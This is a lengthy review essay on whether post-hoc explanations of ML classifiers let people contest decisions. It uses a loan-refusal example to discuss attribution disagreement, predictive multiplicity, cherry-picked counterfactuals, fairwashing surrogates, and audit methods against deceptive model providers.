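*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on several kinds of data. One of the models was a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants to predict the COMPAS risk level. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants, meaning the two methods tended to put the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On photographs,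 by contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often run into disagreements between explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

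Explanations can differ even when critics use only one method, if the model can vary. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions, and finds that their SHAP attributions can still differ, as can the changes that would get a person a better result. Outside critics who explain a copy of a classifier may therefore get attributions that don't match the original's.

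Some disagreements are noise, which a critic with enough queries can detect by running the same method several times. Others remain however many samples the methods use, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct, and they want researchers to state their reference and other assumptions whenever they publish attributions. This is good advice for lenders too, since Ana would learn very little from SHAP values without a stated reference.

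*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between LIME and two versions of SHAP as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, but methods can also agree because they share an assumption. For example, if two versions of SHAP both compared Ana with successful applicants in area B, both would find that her address had no effect.

Turning attributions into words can also introduce errors. Pratama and Tseng used a small language model to write a short explanation from the main attributions for one applicant. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation omitted it. The explanation also listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as raising the risk, although the attributions showed that all three lowered it. This was a single case with a model of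 only 2.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. Pratama and Tseng recommend using software to check that every feature in the text appears in the list of attributions and that the text gives the correct direction of its effect. This check would have caught the three reversed effects.

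## Whether an explanation gives grounds to challenge a decision

An accurate, easy-to-read explanation can still be useless to Ana in a dispute with her lender. It may not show her how the lender treats anyone else, and it may give her no reason to think that refusing her was a mistake.

### What Ana learns beyond the refusal

Before she gets an explanation, Ana knows that the lender refused her, and she may know what kind of model it uses. Many models fit these facts. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, in this case other applicants.

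Suppose f is the lender's model and F is the set of all models that it could be, as far as Ana knows. The definition compares two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the models in F that give Ana the same output as f.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation she received would also be correct.

We can draw a random sample of other applicants and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if the list for F_explain can turn out shorter. If the lists are always identical, however large the sample, the explanation lets Ana rule out nothing new about other applicants.

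The result depends on what Ana already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues' proof applies to features that vary continuously. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used to classify any one case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if Ana also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function (one smooth enough to have a gradient everywhere) | A limit on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
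| SHAP values | Any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Any decision tree or differentiable function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on how fast the score changes plus the counterfactual's own score |

An anchor with 100% precision and a counterfactual known to be the closest are both informative for trees of any depth, because each marks out a region where the output stays the same. But most software looks for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

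The proofs that explanations are uninformative mostly work by taking any model that refuses Ana and altering it only in tiny regions until it fits her explanation. No one in the sample falls in those regions, so the model's outputs for the sample stay the same. For example, if the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 35, a deep enough decision tree could approve incomes between 34.99 and 35.01 and still refuse someone who earns 36.

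Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, since the same results hold for any finite number. The reader could work out the lender's formula from the three letters only because they knew it was linear.

However, these results concern what Ana can rule out with certainty. If a short formula fits a thousand letters and then correctly predicts the next hundred, it is probably close to the lender's rule, even though a bizarre model could have produced the same letters. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work.

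The assumption about continuous features also matters, because if incomes vary continuously, no other applicant will match Ana's counterfactual exactly. But an address is either in area A or in area B, and lenders often record incomes in round numbers. Ana therefore learns from the counterfactual about her address how the lender would treat other real applicants in area A with her income and debt.

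An explanation can also count as informative while adding very little information. A tree with a depth of three can give at most eight scores. Ana's score is one of them, and a counterfactual accounts for another, which leaves six for everyone else instead of seven. That is enough to meet the definition. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and do not yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

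An owner could supply the missing knowledge without revealing the weights by stating the maximum depth of its tree, guaranteeing that no smaller change would have reversed the decision, or giving a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the lender tells Ana that an income of 37 would have given her a score of 32, which is 2 above her threshold, and that a change of 1 in income never changes the score by more than 1. She then knows that it would approve her at any income from 35 to 39 if her debt and address stayed the same. If the lender had instead told her about an income of 35, which only just reaches the threshold, she could not have used the same limit to learn about other incomes. Either way, she has to take the lender's word for the limit.

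### Recourse, contestation and four levels of error

Even an informative explanation may not show that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things Ana might want. Recourse means changing her circumstances to get a different decision that she and the lender both accept as correct, such as by raising her income to 35 and reapplying. Contestation means challenging the refusal as mistaken so that the lender reverses it. Researchers have developed many methods for recourse but few for contestation.

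The paper defines a mistake by comparing the lender's actual decision with two decisions the lender would make if it knew more. Suppose the lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

- The normatively correct decision depends on whether Ana herself would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision depends on p(x), the true share of people with Ana's features who repay. The lender should approve her if p(x) > 0.8.
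- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that share, which it calculates from the features on record.

If 85% of people with Ana's features repay but the model estimates 75%, the refusal is epistemically wrong. If the true share is 75%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong if Ana would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the possible complaints in four levels, from strongest to weakest:

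| Level | What Ana would have to show | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay | Facts that the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | People with her features are likely enough to repay | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender is wrong about someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
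| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

All four levels measure the lender's decision against the lender's own aims. Ana could also object to those aims, or argue that nobody should lose a loan because of an address. The paper accepts that such ethical complaints are legitimate but doesn't cover them. This leaves out a large part of Ana's case, because if borrowers in area B do default more often, refusing her the loan could be epistemically correct and still unfair.

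### When an explanation conflicts with intuition

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) found a common idea throughout the legal and technical literature that explanations help by describing a model's rules, so that readers can use their intuition to judge whether the rules are good. This can work very well. One model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which anyone who knows about asthma would question. These patients had done better in the hospital data, but only because they came in sooner and got more intensive treatment.

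Selbst and Barocas also warn that intuition is unreliable. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas could not agree on which animal had been in the snow, and they realised that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round. Intuition is also little help with patterns that are merely strange. For example, a study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, and it is hard to say whether this means anything. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why a model has its rules.

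Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that even if the intuition is correct, a conflict between it and an explanation proves only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

A decision tree of unlimited depth, trained on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Few people would expect a larger request to improve someone's chances. Such similar requests should surely get the same answer, so the tree is wrong about at least one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. This was the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and the tree was right on only 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right on 70%.

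A simpler example, adapted from the paper, shows how the error can lie in the approval rather than the refusal. Suppose each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repayment, and the lender wants to approve only applicants whose chance is above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The lender therefore refuses an applicant with x = 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40, and approves one with x = 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The refused applicant can fairly say that two such similar people should get the same decision, but their true chances are 20% and 26%, so the lender should have refused both.

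LIME can show even less. At x = 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as x rises, so LIME would give x a negative weight, although people with a higher x are in fact more likely to repay. This conflict reveals that the model's estimates are wrong, but no nearby decision is wrong, because the model should approve everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 and does.

The intuition that similar people should get the same decision also has limits, because any lender with a threshold has to treat some nearly identical people differently. Ana's lender would refuse an applicant in area B with her debt and an income of 34.9, but approve the same applicant if their income were 35.

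The argument is weaker for anchors. Suppose Ana and the lender agree that anyone who earns at least 30 and owes less than a third of their income is a safe borrower. According to the lender's anchor, it refuses everyone in area B who earns less than 35 and owes at least 10. Some people fit both descriptions, so the lender must be wrong about them. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that there is an error nearby, but the person in their counterexample does not meet the conditions of the agreed rule. Ana does meet them, with an income of 32 and a debt of 10. If the rule has no exceptions, her refusal was wrong, and she can prove it without the anchor. In practice, the lender would probably reply that the rule holds only in area A.

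### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a neural network trained on past loans. Training starts from random weights and involves other arbitrary choices, so the lender could easily have produced a different network that predicts repayment equally well.

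Now suppose the lender repeats the training 100 times, and 30 of the networks approve Ana while 70 refuse her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70% of the networks are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30% are wrong. Nobody has to know which is correct to conclude that

chance that a network is wrong about Ana ≥ min(30%, 70%) = 30%

The probability describes the training process before anyone knows which network it will produce, so it does not mean that there is at least a 30% chance that Ana's refusal was wrong. Once the lender has a network that refuses her, whether the refusal is wrong depends on whether people with her features are likely enough to repay, and the split between the networks does not show whether they are.

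The bound is also a poor measure of how strong Ana's case is. It is the smaller of two shares, so it can never be more than half and cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. If 95 of the 100 networks approved Ana and the lender happened to use one of the five that refused her, the bound would fall to 5%, although most people would think she had a better complaint.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

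- **The features are correct.** If the lender recorded the wrong debt, all 100 networks are judging someone who does not exist. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes a measure that could help with small errors, by counting how often the models conflict when someone changes the features slightly.
- **The lender's network is a random draw from the same process as the other 100.** A lender could hide the disagreement by choosing networks that all refuse Ana, and a critic could exaggerate it by choosing ones that approve her. Even with honest sampling, 100 networks give only a rough estimate. If 30 approve her, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 39%.
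- **The networks are equally good.** The arithmetic would work for bad networks too, but then the lender could reply that its own is better.

The last assumption may often fail. Networks with the same overall accuracy can differ in how well they predict for people like Ana. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a way to use held-out data to correct the pairs of models that disagree most. If the correction makes the predictions more accurate, the models were not equally good to begin with. But a lender may not have the data to check this, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

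Agreement does not prove the models are right either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical classifiers, stresses that predictive multiplicity measures consistency, not correctness. If the past loans misrepresent area B, all 100 networks may refuse Ana for the same bad reason, and the bound would then be zero.

Equally accurate models vary widely in how often they disagree. Two classifiers that each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly might make the same 100 mistakes, or they might make entirely different ones and disagree about 200 people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much less severe than in worst-case calculations.

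Disagreement therefore seems a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They want the developers of high-risk systems to retrain their models, measure how much the resulting models disagree about each person, and pass the results to deployers, so that an employee can look more closely at doubtful cases. They think simple retraining is often enough and that auditors might be able to do it too. An outside critic without the training data could not retrain the model. Freiesleben and colleagues would also tell the person affected, so Ana would learn that a different random start might have got her the loan.

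### Wrong records and overlooked facts

Wrong feature values are easier to use as evidence. If Ana's debt is 4 and the lender recorded 10, she needs to see her record, prove the correct figure, and find out whether it changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend what-if queries for the last step, in which the person affected chooses some inputs and sees the model's outputs. One query with a debt of 4 would show Ana that the lender should have approved her. Glenn Rodríguez could have used a what-if query to find out whether the mistake on his COMPAS form had changed his score.

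This argument assumes that the model is correct and only the data are wrong. In theory the lender could deny that the model is correct, but it would then be questioning the model it uses for all its customers. Ana can still argue separately that the model is unreliable. She would then be saying that the refusal was wrong if the model is right, and that the lender has no good basis for it otherwise.

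Selbst and Barocas are wary of letting people experiment with a model. From a few queries, users may infer a simple rule that does not exist, such as that one feature always counts against them by the same amount. The experience might placate them without informing them. This is a serious problem for someone trying to understand how a complex model works, as the results of Günther and colleagues also suggest. It is much less serious for someone correcting a record, such as Ana, because she needs only one query to learn the output for her true features.

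The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Ana might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker that predicts as well as possible from the information it has will not, on average, make more normatively wrong decisions when it uses additional features.

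Ana's contract is very different from the features this theorem covers, which the lender knows for everyone. Applicants who volunteer facts will mostly choose those that help them. The lender also has no model that includes the contract, so a person has to decide how much it matters, and Ana has to persuade them. But the contract bears directly on whether she can repay, and such evidence is often as close as anyone can get to the strongest level, because nobody can observe in advance whether she would repay.

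### Counterfactuals that the applicant chooses

Huang and Grote (2026) are more hopeful about counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, partly because they require less of them. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they think showing a serious possibility of error is enough to contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues are right that a conflict with intuition rarely justifies a reversal, but it may still justify a review. However, if most models make errors near most people, a lender that accepted every such conflict as grounds for review would have to review nearly every refusal.

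A counterfactual is most useful when it changes a feature that the decision-maker should not have used. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, whom an employer's model rejected but would have accepted if he were white. They say he may demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough, or even if the software ranks that as a smaller change. He does not have to show that the model discriminates against his group as a whole. Ana's counterfactual about her address could support a similar challenge, but only if the law or the lender's own rules make the address an improper reason.

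Counterfactuals for recourse and for contestation will usually differ. Recourse requires features that people can change, such as savings, while complaints of discrimination often concern features that they can't, such as race or age. An owner that always reports the easiest change will therefore tend to leave out the evidence that a critic needs. Checking every possibility also takes many tests, because a decision may depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five such features and one alternative value for each, there are 31 combinations to test.

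Huang and Grote accept that counterfactuals work badly for some other mistakes. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt, a counterfactual will reveal the error only if it happens to mention debt, so it is simpler to show applicants their records. A person may also need expert knowledge to see that a pattern does not apply to them. In one example, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but he has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would help him only if he knew that he had the disorder and how it and his diet affect his iron levels.

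One proposal is to let people choose their own counterfactuals and submit several, so that the model's owner could no longer pick the ones that suit it. But the owner would still have to limit the number of queries, which makes people less likely to find the evidence they need to challenge a decision.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) develops a similar idea in more detail. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered inputs to the version of the model that made it. If a change that should not matter reversed the outcome, the person would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. Regulators would define in advance which changes should not matter, so Ana would need their list to include a change of address. Stewart thinks that a limit of 50 queries would stop people from mapping a model. This may be true of complicated models,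 but the proposed interface shows scores, and a few scores are enough to work out the lender's formula.

Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, challengers who had obtained evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109, and challengers without such evidence won 1 of 11. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence about the system's behavior, and all four lost.

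These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may itself persuade a court to grant access. Stewart classified all the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Vague complaints were therefore more likely to end up in the group without access. The number of resolved cases without access is also inconsistent, at 11 in one table and 13 in another. Stewart accepts that the data cannot show that access causes people to win, and bases the proposal on fairness instead.

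A person with 50 queries also has to know what to try. Huang and Grote suggest that model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, should list the features that usually matter most. They also want case workers, like the experts Vredenburgh proposes, to help people choose their queries, although this would cost more. Ana might use all her queries to test different incomes and debts and never think of changing her address. A case worker who had seen other complaints from area B would probably suggest that first.

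## Explanations supplied by the model owner, and how outsiders can check them

A case worker's suggestions would help Ana only if she could query the lender's classifier. She can't, so she depends on whatever explanation the lender writes. Suppose it tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 35. That is true, but she would also have got it with a debt of 4, or with an address in area A. She can't tell whether the lender chose the income explanation because it was the most useful to her or the least likely to cause trouble.

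### The case against relying on the owner

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that nobody should rely on explanations like this in a dispute. They have no objection to them in cooperative settings, such as when engineers are looking for faults in their own model. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, and there their argument runs as follows:

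1. The owner and the critic have opposed interests. Ana wants grounds for a complaint, and the lender wants a refusal that nobody can contest.
2. Many different explanations fit the same decision.
3. None of them is the one true explanation, so a critic can't object that the owner gave the wrong one.
4. The owner can therefore choose a harmless explanation from among the plausible ones.

Opposed interests matter less when two people deal with each other for years, because someone who keeps giving bad reasons loses the other's trust. Ana and her lender have only a single exchange. The argument holds even if the lender is honest, because it requires only that Ana has no way to tell.

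The evidence for the second premise is strong. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. The explanation also depends on the method, its settings, the reference group and the choice of model. In one test, two models agreed on 94% of diabetes patients, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about the person. These differences can arise without tampering, since a lender that picks one of two equally accurate models also picks its explanations, even if unintentionally.

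The third premise is more debatable. Bordt and colleagues compare explaining a complicated model to sorting data into clusters, where two reasonable methods can give different groups and no fact settles which is right. Tests can rule out absurd methods, such as one whose results do not depend on the model at all, but they can't show which of the sensible methods is correct. This argument is convincing for a large neural network but less so for Ana's lender, whose whole rule fits into two sentences that anyone would accept as the true account of it. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, although they know of no research on how such models fare in disputes.

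But the conclusion holds for Ana even without the third premise. Her lender has a true and complete explanation and can still send her only one accurate fragment of it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that researchers have shown more than once that discriminatory classifiers can come with harmless-looking explanations. It concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model treats groups alike in its reasoning.

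Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner who can check the explanations should ignore them and test the decisions instead. To find out whether an explanation is related to the model at all, the examiner has to send the model inputs and look at the outputs. With that access, the examiner can resubmit old applications with a new address and count how many decisions change. An examiner who also had the source code and training data could run more powerful tests, but still could not determine which of two sensible explanations was correct.

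They do not claim that queries can reveal everything that matters legally, and they warn that examining a system built by a large team may take more people and money than an examiner has. Their advice is sound for a regulator but does not help Ana, who has no access. They also assume that the lender would answer an examiner's test applications honestly.

### Comparing one person's reason with another's result

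Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, studied what someone in Ana's position can find out alone. They compare the model owner to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Someone turned away can confirm only that they are wearing those shoes and that the bouncer refused them, and the false explanation fits both facts.

They prove that an outsider can't detect a false explanation from that explanation alone. They divide the features into those the owner admits to using and those it would rather hide. They then pair every possible classifier that uses only the admitted features with its opposite, which reverses every decision. Exactly one classifier in each pair refuses Ana, so half of all classifiers that use only the admitted features would have refused her, and she can't rule out that the lender used one of them.

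If a nightclub bouncer says he turned someone away because of their shoes, but lets in another person wearing the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every feature the owner says the classifier uses but get different results. Such a pair exists if and only if the classifier also uses a hidden feature, so finding one proves that the owner's explanation is incomplete. Campaigners already test clubs this way by sending people who differ in only one respect.

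Failing to find a pair proves much less. If a share p of all possible pairs is incoherent, the chance of testing n random pairs and missing every one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To estimate p, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records, then swapped the values of four sensitive features among 50 test applicants. Swapping sex and marital status changed 0.27% of the networks' decisions, and swapping all four features at once changed 4.25%. They report that a user would need to test 2,555 pairs in the first case and 160 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. By the formula, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and 1,704 and 107 pairs would be enough for 99%. That is still far more than one applicant can manage, and an owner can block anyone who sends too many queries.

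Blunt discrimination is easier to find. Suppose testers send the lender pairs of applications that are identical except for the address, and it approves 60% of those from area A and 45% of those from area B. Suppose also that it never rejects an application from area A while approving its match from area B. The decisions then differ in 15% of pairs, and testing 29 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that differs.

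The test depends on knowing all the admitted features. If Ana found someone in area A with her income and debt who got the loan, the lender could answer that the other applicant had been in their job longer. An applicant may not know what the admitted features are. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found up to 893 features in Facebook's system for choosing advertisements.

They also assume that an explanation gives a sufficient reason, so that anyone who fits it gets the same result. "We refused you because your income was 32 and your debt was 10" is a reason of this kind, and the applicant in area A would be a counterexample to it. The lender's actual letter said that Ana would have got the loan with an income of 35, which is true whatever happened to anyone else. Comparing the two applicants would reveal that her address may have counted, but it would not show that the letter was false.

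Yadav and colleagues object in *ExpProof* that consistency checks leave the customer to prove that the explanation is wrong, and that individual customers can't realistically collect enough decisions and explanations to do so. A group of refused applicants might collect enough by giving their letters to a journalist or an advice centre. Someone could then search the letters for incoherent pairs without querying the lender.

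### Detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals

A lender that chooses the counterfactual about income may be cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. The definition requires the owner to have a procedure for producing counterfactuals and a way to rank them, for instance by how few features they change. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced one that ranks higher.

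Ana's lender might have done nothing wrong under this definition. All three of her counterfactuals change a single feature, so they tie when ranked by the number of changes. The definition requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, and Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking is inadequate. A lender that always broke ties in favour of income would be following its procedure, but it would never tell applicants about area B.

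How much an auditor can detect depends on what the owner discloses. An auditor who has the model, the software, the ranking method and all the random settings can rerun the procedure and check whether the same counterfactual ranks first. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census records with a simulated owner that avoided any counterfactual mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. When the owner claimed to rank counterfactuals by their overall distance from the original case, checking ten people exposed the avoidance. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, checking those ten people revealed no problem. The auditor had to check 100 people to find eight for whom the owner had passed over a better counterfactual.

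Even if a rerun reproduces the explanation exactly, this shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. A rerun cannot reveal whether the owner first tried other procedures without reporting them, or chose its ranking after seeing which counterfactual each ranking placed first.

When the owner discloses less, the auditor has to look for indirect signs, such as counterfactuals that are worse than they should be. This works badly because the software's random choices affect their quality so much. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 matched pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes, although the restriction would be expected to increase the number. An auditor who saw only the quality scores could easily mistake an honest owner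 for a dishonest one, or the reverse.

Outsiders who have only the explanations generally cannot detect cherry-picking, unless the owner has said something about its model that limits what the explanations can be. Suppose Ana's lender claimed to use a formula based only on income and debt. It told her that someone with her debt of 10 needs an income of 35, but it told an applicant in area A with the same debt that an income of 25 was enough. No formula based only on income and debt could produce both thresholds, so the two letters would prove that the lender's description was false. A lender that says nothing about its model avoids this risk, which is a good reason for regulators to require a description.

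Hinns and colleagues conclude that restricting the owner's choices in advance is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. They want regulators to agree on a procedure for each industry, including the ranking and the random settings. The details would matter a great deal, because a standard that required the smallest change could still leave out Ana's address, while one that required every change to a single feature that would reverse the decision would put all three counterfactuals in her letter.

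### Detecting misleading surrogates

An owner may instead offer a surrogate of its whole classifier, such as a short decision tree, and the tree may look fairer than the classifier. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, developed a check for this called FRAUD-Detect. It suits a situation in which a group of people complain and give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor runs the owner's surrogate on the same people and calculates two numbers for each group:

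- T is the share of the people the classifier approved whom the surrogate also approves.
- F is the share of the people the classifier refused whom the surrogate approves.

Even a surrogate that hasn't been manipulated makes mistakes, but it should make them at similar rates in both groups. FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between the groups into one number using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flags the surrogate if that number exceeds a threshold.

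The journalist's surrogate that left out the area rule would do badly. In area A it matches the lender exactly, so F is 0. In area B it wrongly approves 30% of applicants. If the lender refuses 60% of area B applicants in total, F is 50% there. The alarm shows that the surrogate should not be used to compare the two areas, but it does not prove dishonesty, because the journalist made the surrogate in good faith.

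The threshold can't be zero, because even an honest surrogate usually makes an unfair classifier look fairer. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

gap in the surrogate's approval rates = (T − F) × gap in the classifier's approval rates

With a T of 95% and an F of 10%, a real gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 17. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some such shrinkage is unavoidable when the classifier is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect.

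In experiments with court, census and bank data, the divergence rose as surrogates understated the gap more. For one classifier trained on the COMPAS data, halving the gap shown by the surrogate roughly quadrupled the divergence. Calculations for a classifier with a gap of 21.4 percentage points showed how much an owner who knew about the check could hide. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate could pass while showing no gap at all. With a threshold of 0.1, any accurate surrogate that passed had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points, so the owner could still hide half of the gap. An even stricter threshold would wrongly flag more honest surrogates.

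The auditor already has the classifier's decisions and knows who belongs to which group, so they could calculate the gap directly without the surrogate, as Bordt and colleagues would recommend. FRAUD-Detect is useful more narrowly, for deciding whether to rely on the surrogate for anything else. It covers only gaps in approval rates between two groups, and people who join a complaint are unlikely to be typical applicants.

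### Using explanations to shorten an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that explanations can save an auditor a lot of work, even if the auditor can always test decisions, provided that the owner is truthful. The auditor in the paper wants to know whether a classifier is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing this feature alone would sometimes change the result. Each time the auditor sends a case, the owner returns the decision and an explanation.

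Without explanations, the auditor can only try random pairs of cases that differ in the feature. If the two cases get different results in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs to try 459 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding one such pair.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can replace all the others. It has to be the closest one in straight-line distance, because its changes are then proportional to the weights, and a feature that does not change has a weight of zero. The auditor also has to let every feature vary. Suppose the lender used the single-threshold version of its rule and recorded area A as 0 and area B as 1. Ana's closest counterfactual would then raise her income by 0.03, lower her debt by 0.015 and lower the area number by 0.3. Nobody could move three-tenths of the way out of area B, but an auditor could see at once from this change that her address counts. If the lender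 had kept the address fixed, the counterfactual would make far more sense to Ana but would not show an auditor whether it counts.

Anchors are less reliable. A truthful owner can give an anchor that covers only cases the auditor could already have classified, which saves no queries. On census data, however, more typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to work out a linear classifier by more than half.

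For decision trees, the natural explanation is the path a case takes through the tree. If the feature appears on the path, the auditor has found it, and if not, the auditor alters the case so that it takes a different branch. In the worst case this means exploring the whole tree, but the average was much lower in experiments with trees up to 15 levels deep:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
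|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Explanations no longer save the auditor work when the owner may be lying. If the owner answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice, and suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but this can take more work than testing the feature directly. By the paper's formula, checking an anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 sample cases, compared with 459 pairs for the direct test. The auditor can easily check that a counterfactual changes the decision by submitting it, but confirming that no closer one exists can be very hard.

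*XAudit* therefore supports Bordt and colleagues' argument in the cases it was meant for and corrects it slightly in others. Examiners who trust the owner should use its explanations to decide what to test next; otherwise, they should examine the model's decisions directly.

### Hiding which cases the auditor is testing

Testing decisions has its own weakness, because an owner that recognises an audit can behave better during it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than they otherwise would have.

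Very few false answers may be enough to mislead an audit. Suppose an auditor tests 200 cases from each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Each false answer can change one group's rate by half a point, so two can bring the gap within the limit.

An auditor can set traps by including cases for which the correct answer is already known. Godinot and colleagues call them canaries. If the owner falsifies m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

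1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the owner fails to recognise a canary. With 20 canaries and q = 1, an auditor would catch the owner only about 10% of the time if it falsified two of 400 answers, but 88% of the time if it had to falsify 40. Real decisions make good canaries. For example, Ana's refusal letter is evidence of what the lender decided about her, so a regulator could slip her application in among the others.

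The new protocol, R²esPIR, aims to force a dishonest owner to falsify more answers. The auditor and the owner first agree on a pool of cases much larger than the audit needs. The owner labels every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from all the labels. The auditor then collects the labels for only some of the cases through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the owner from learning which cases the auditor chose. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the owner's computer combines it with the entire list of labels, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. In one version of the method, the auditor can also check that the labels still match the digest, so the owner can't change them after sending it.

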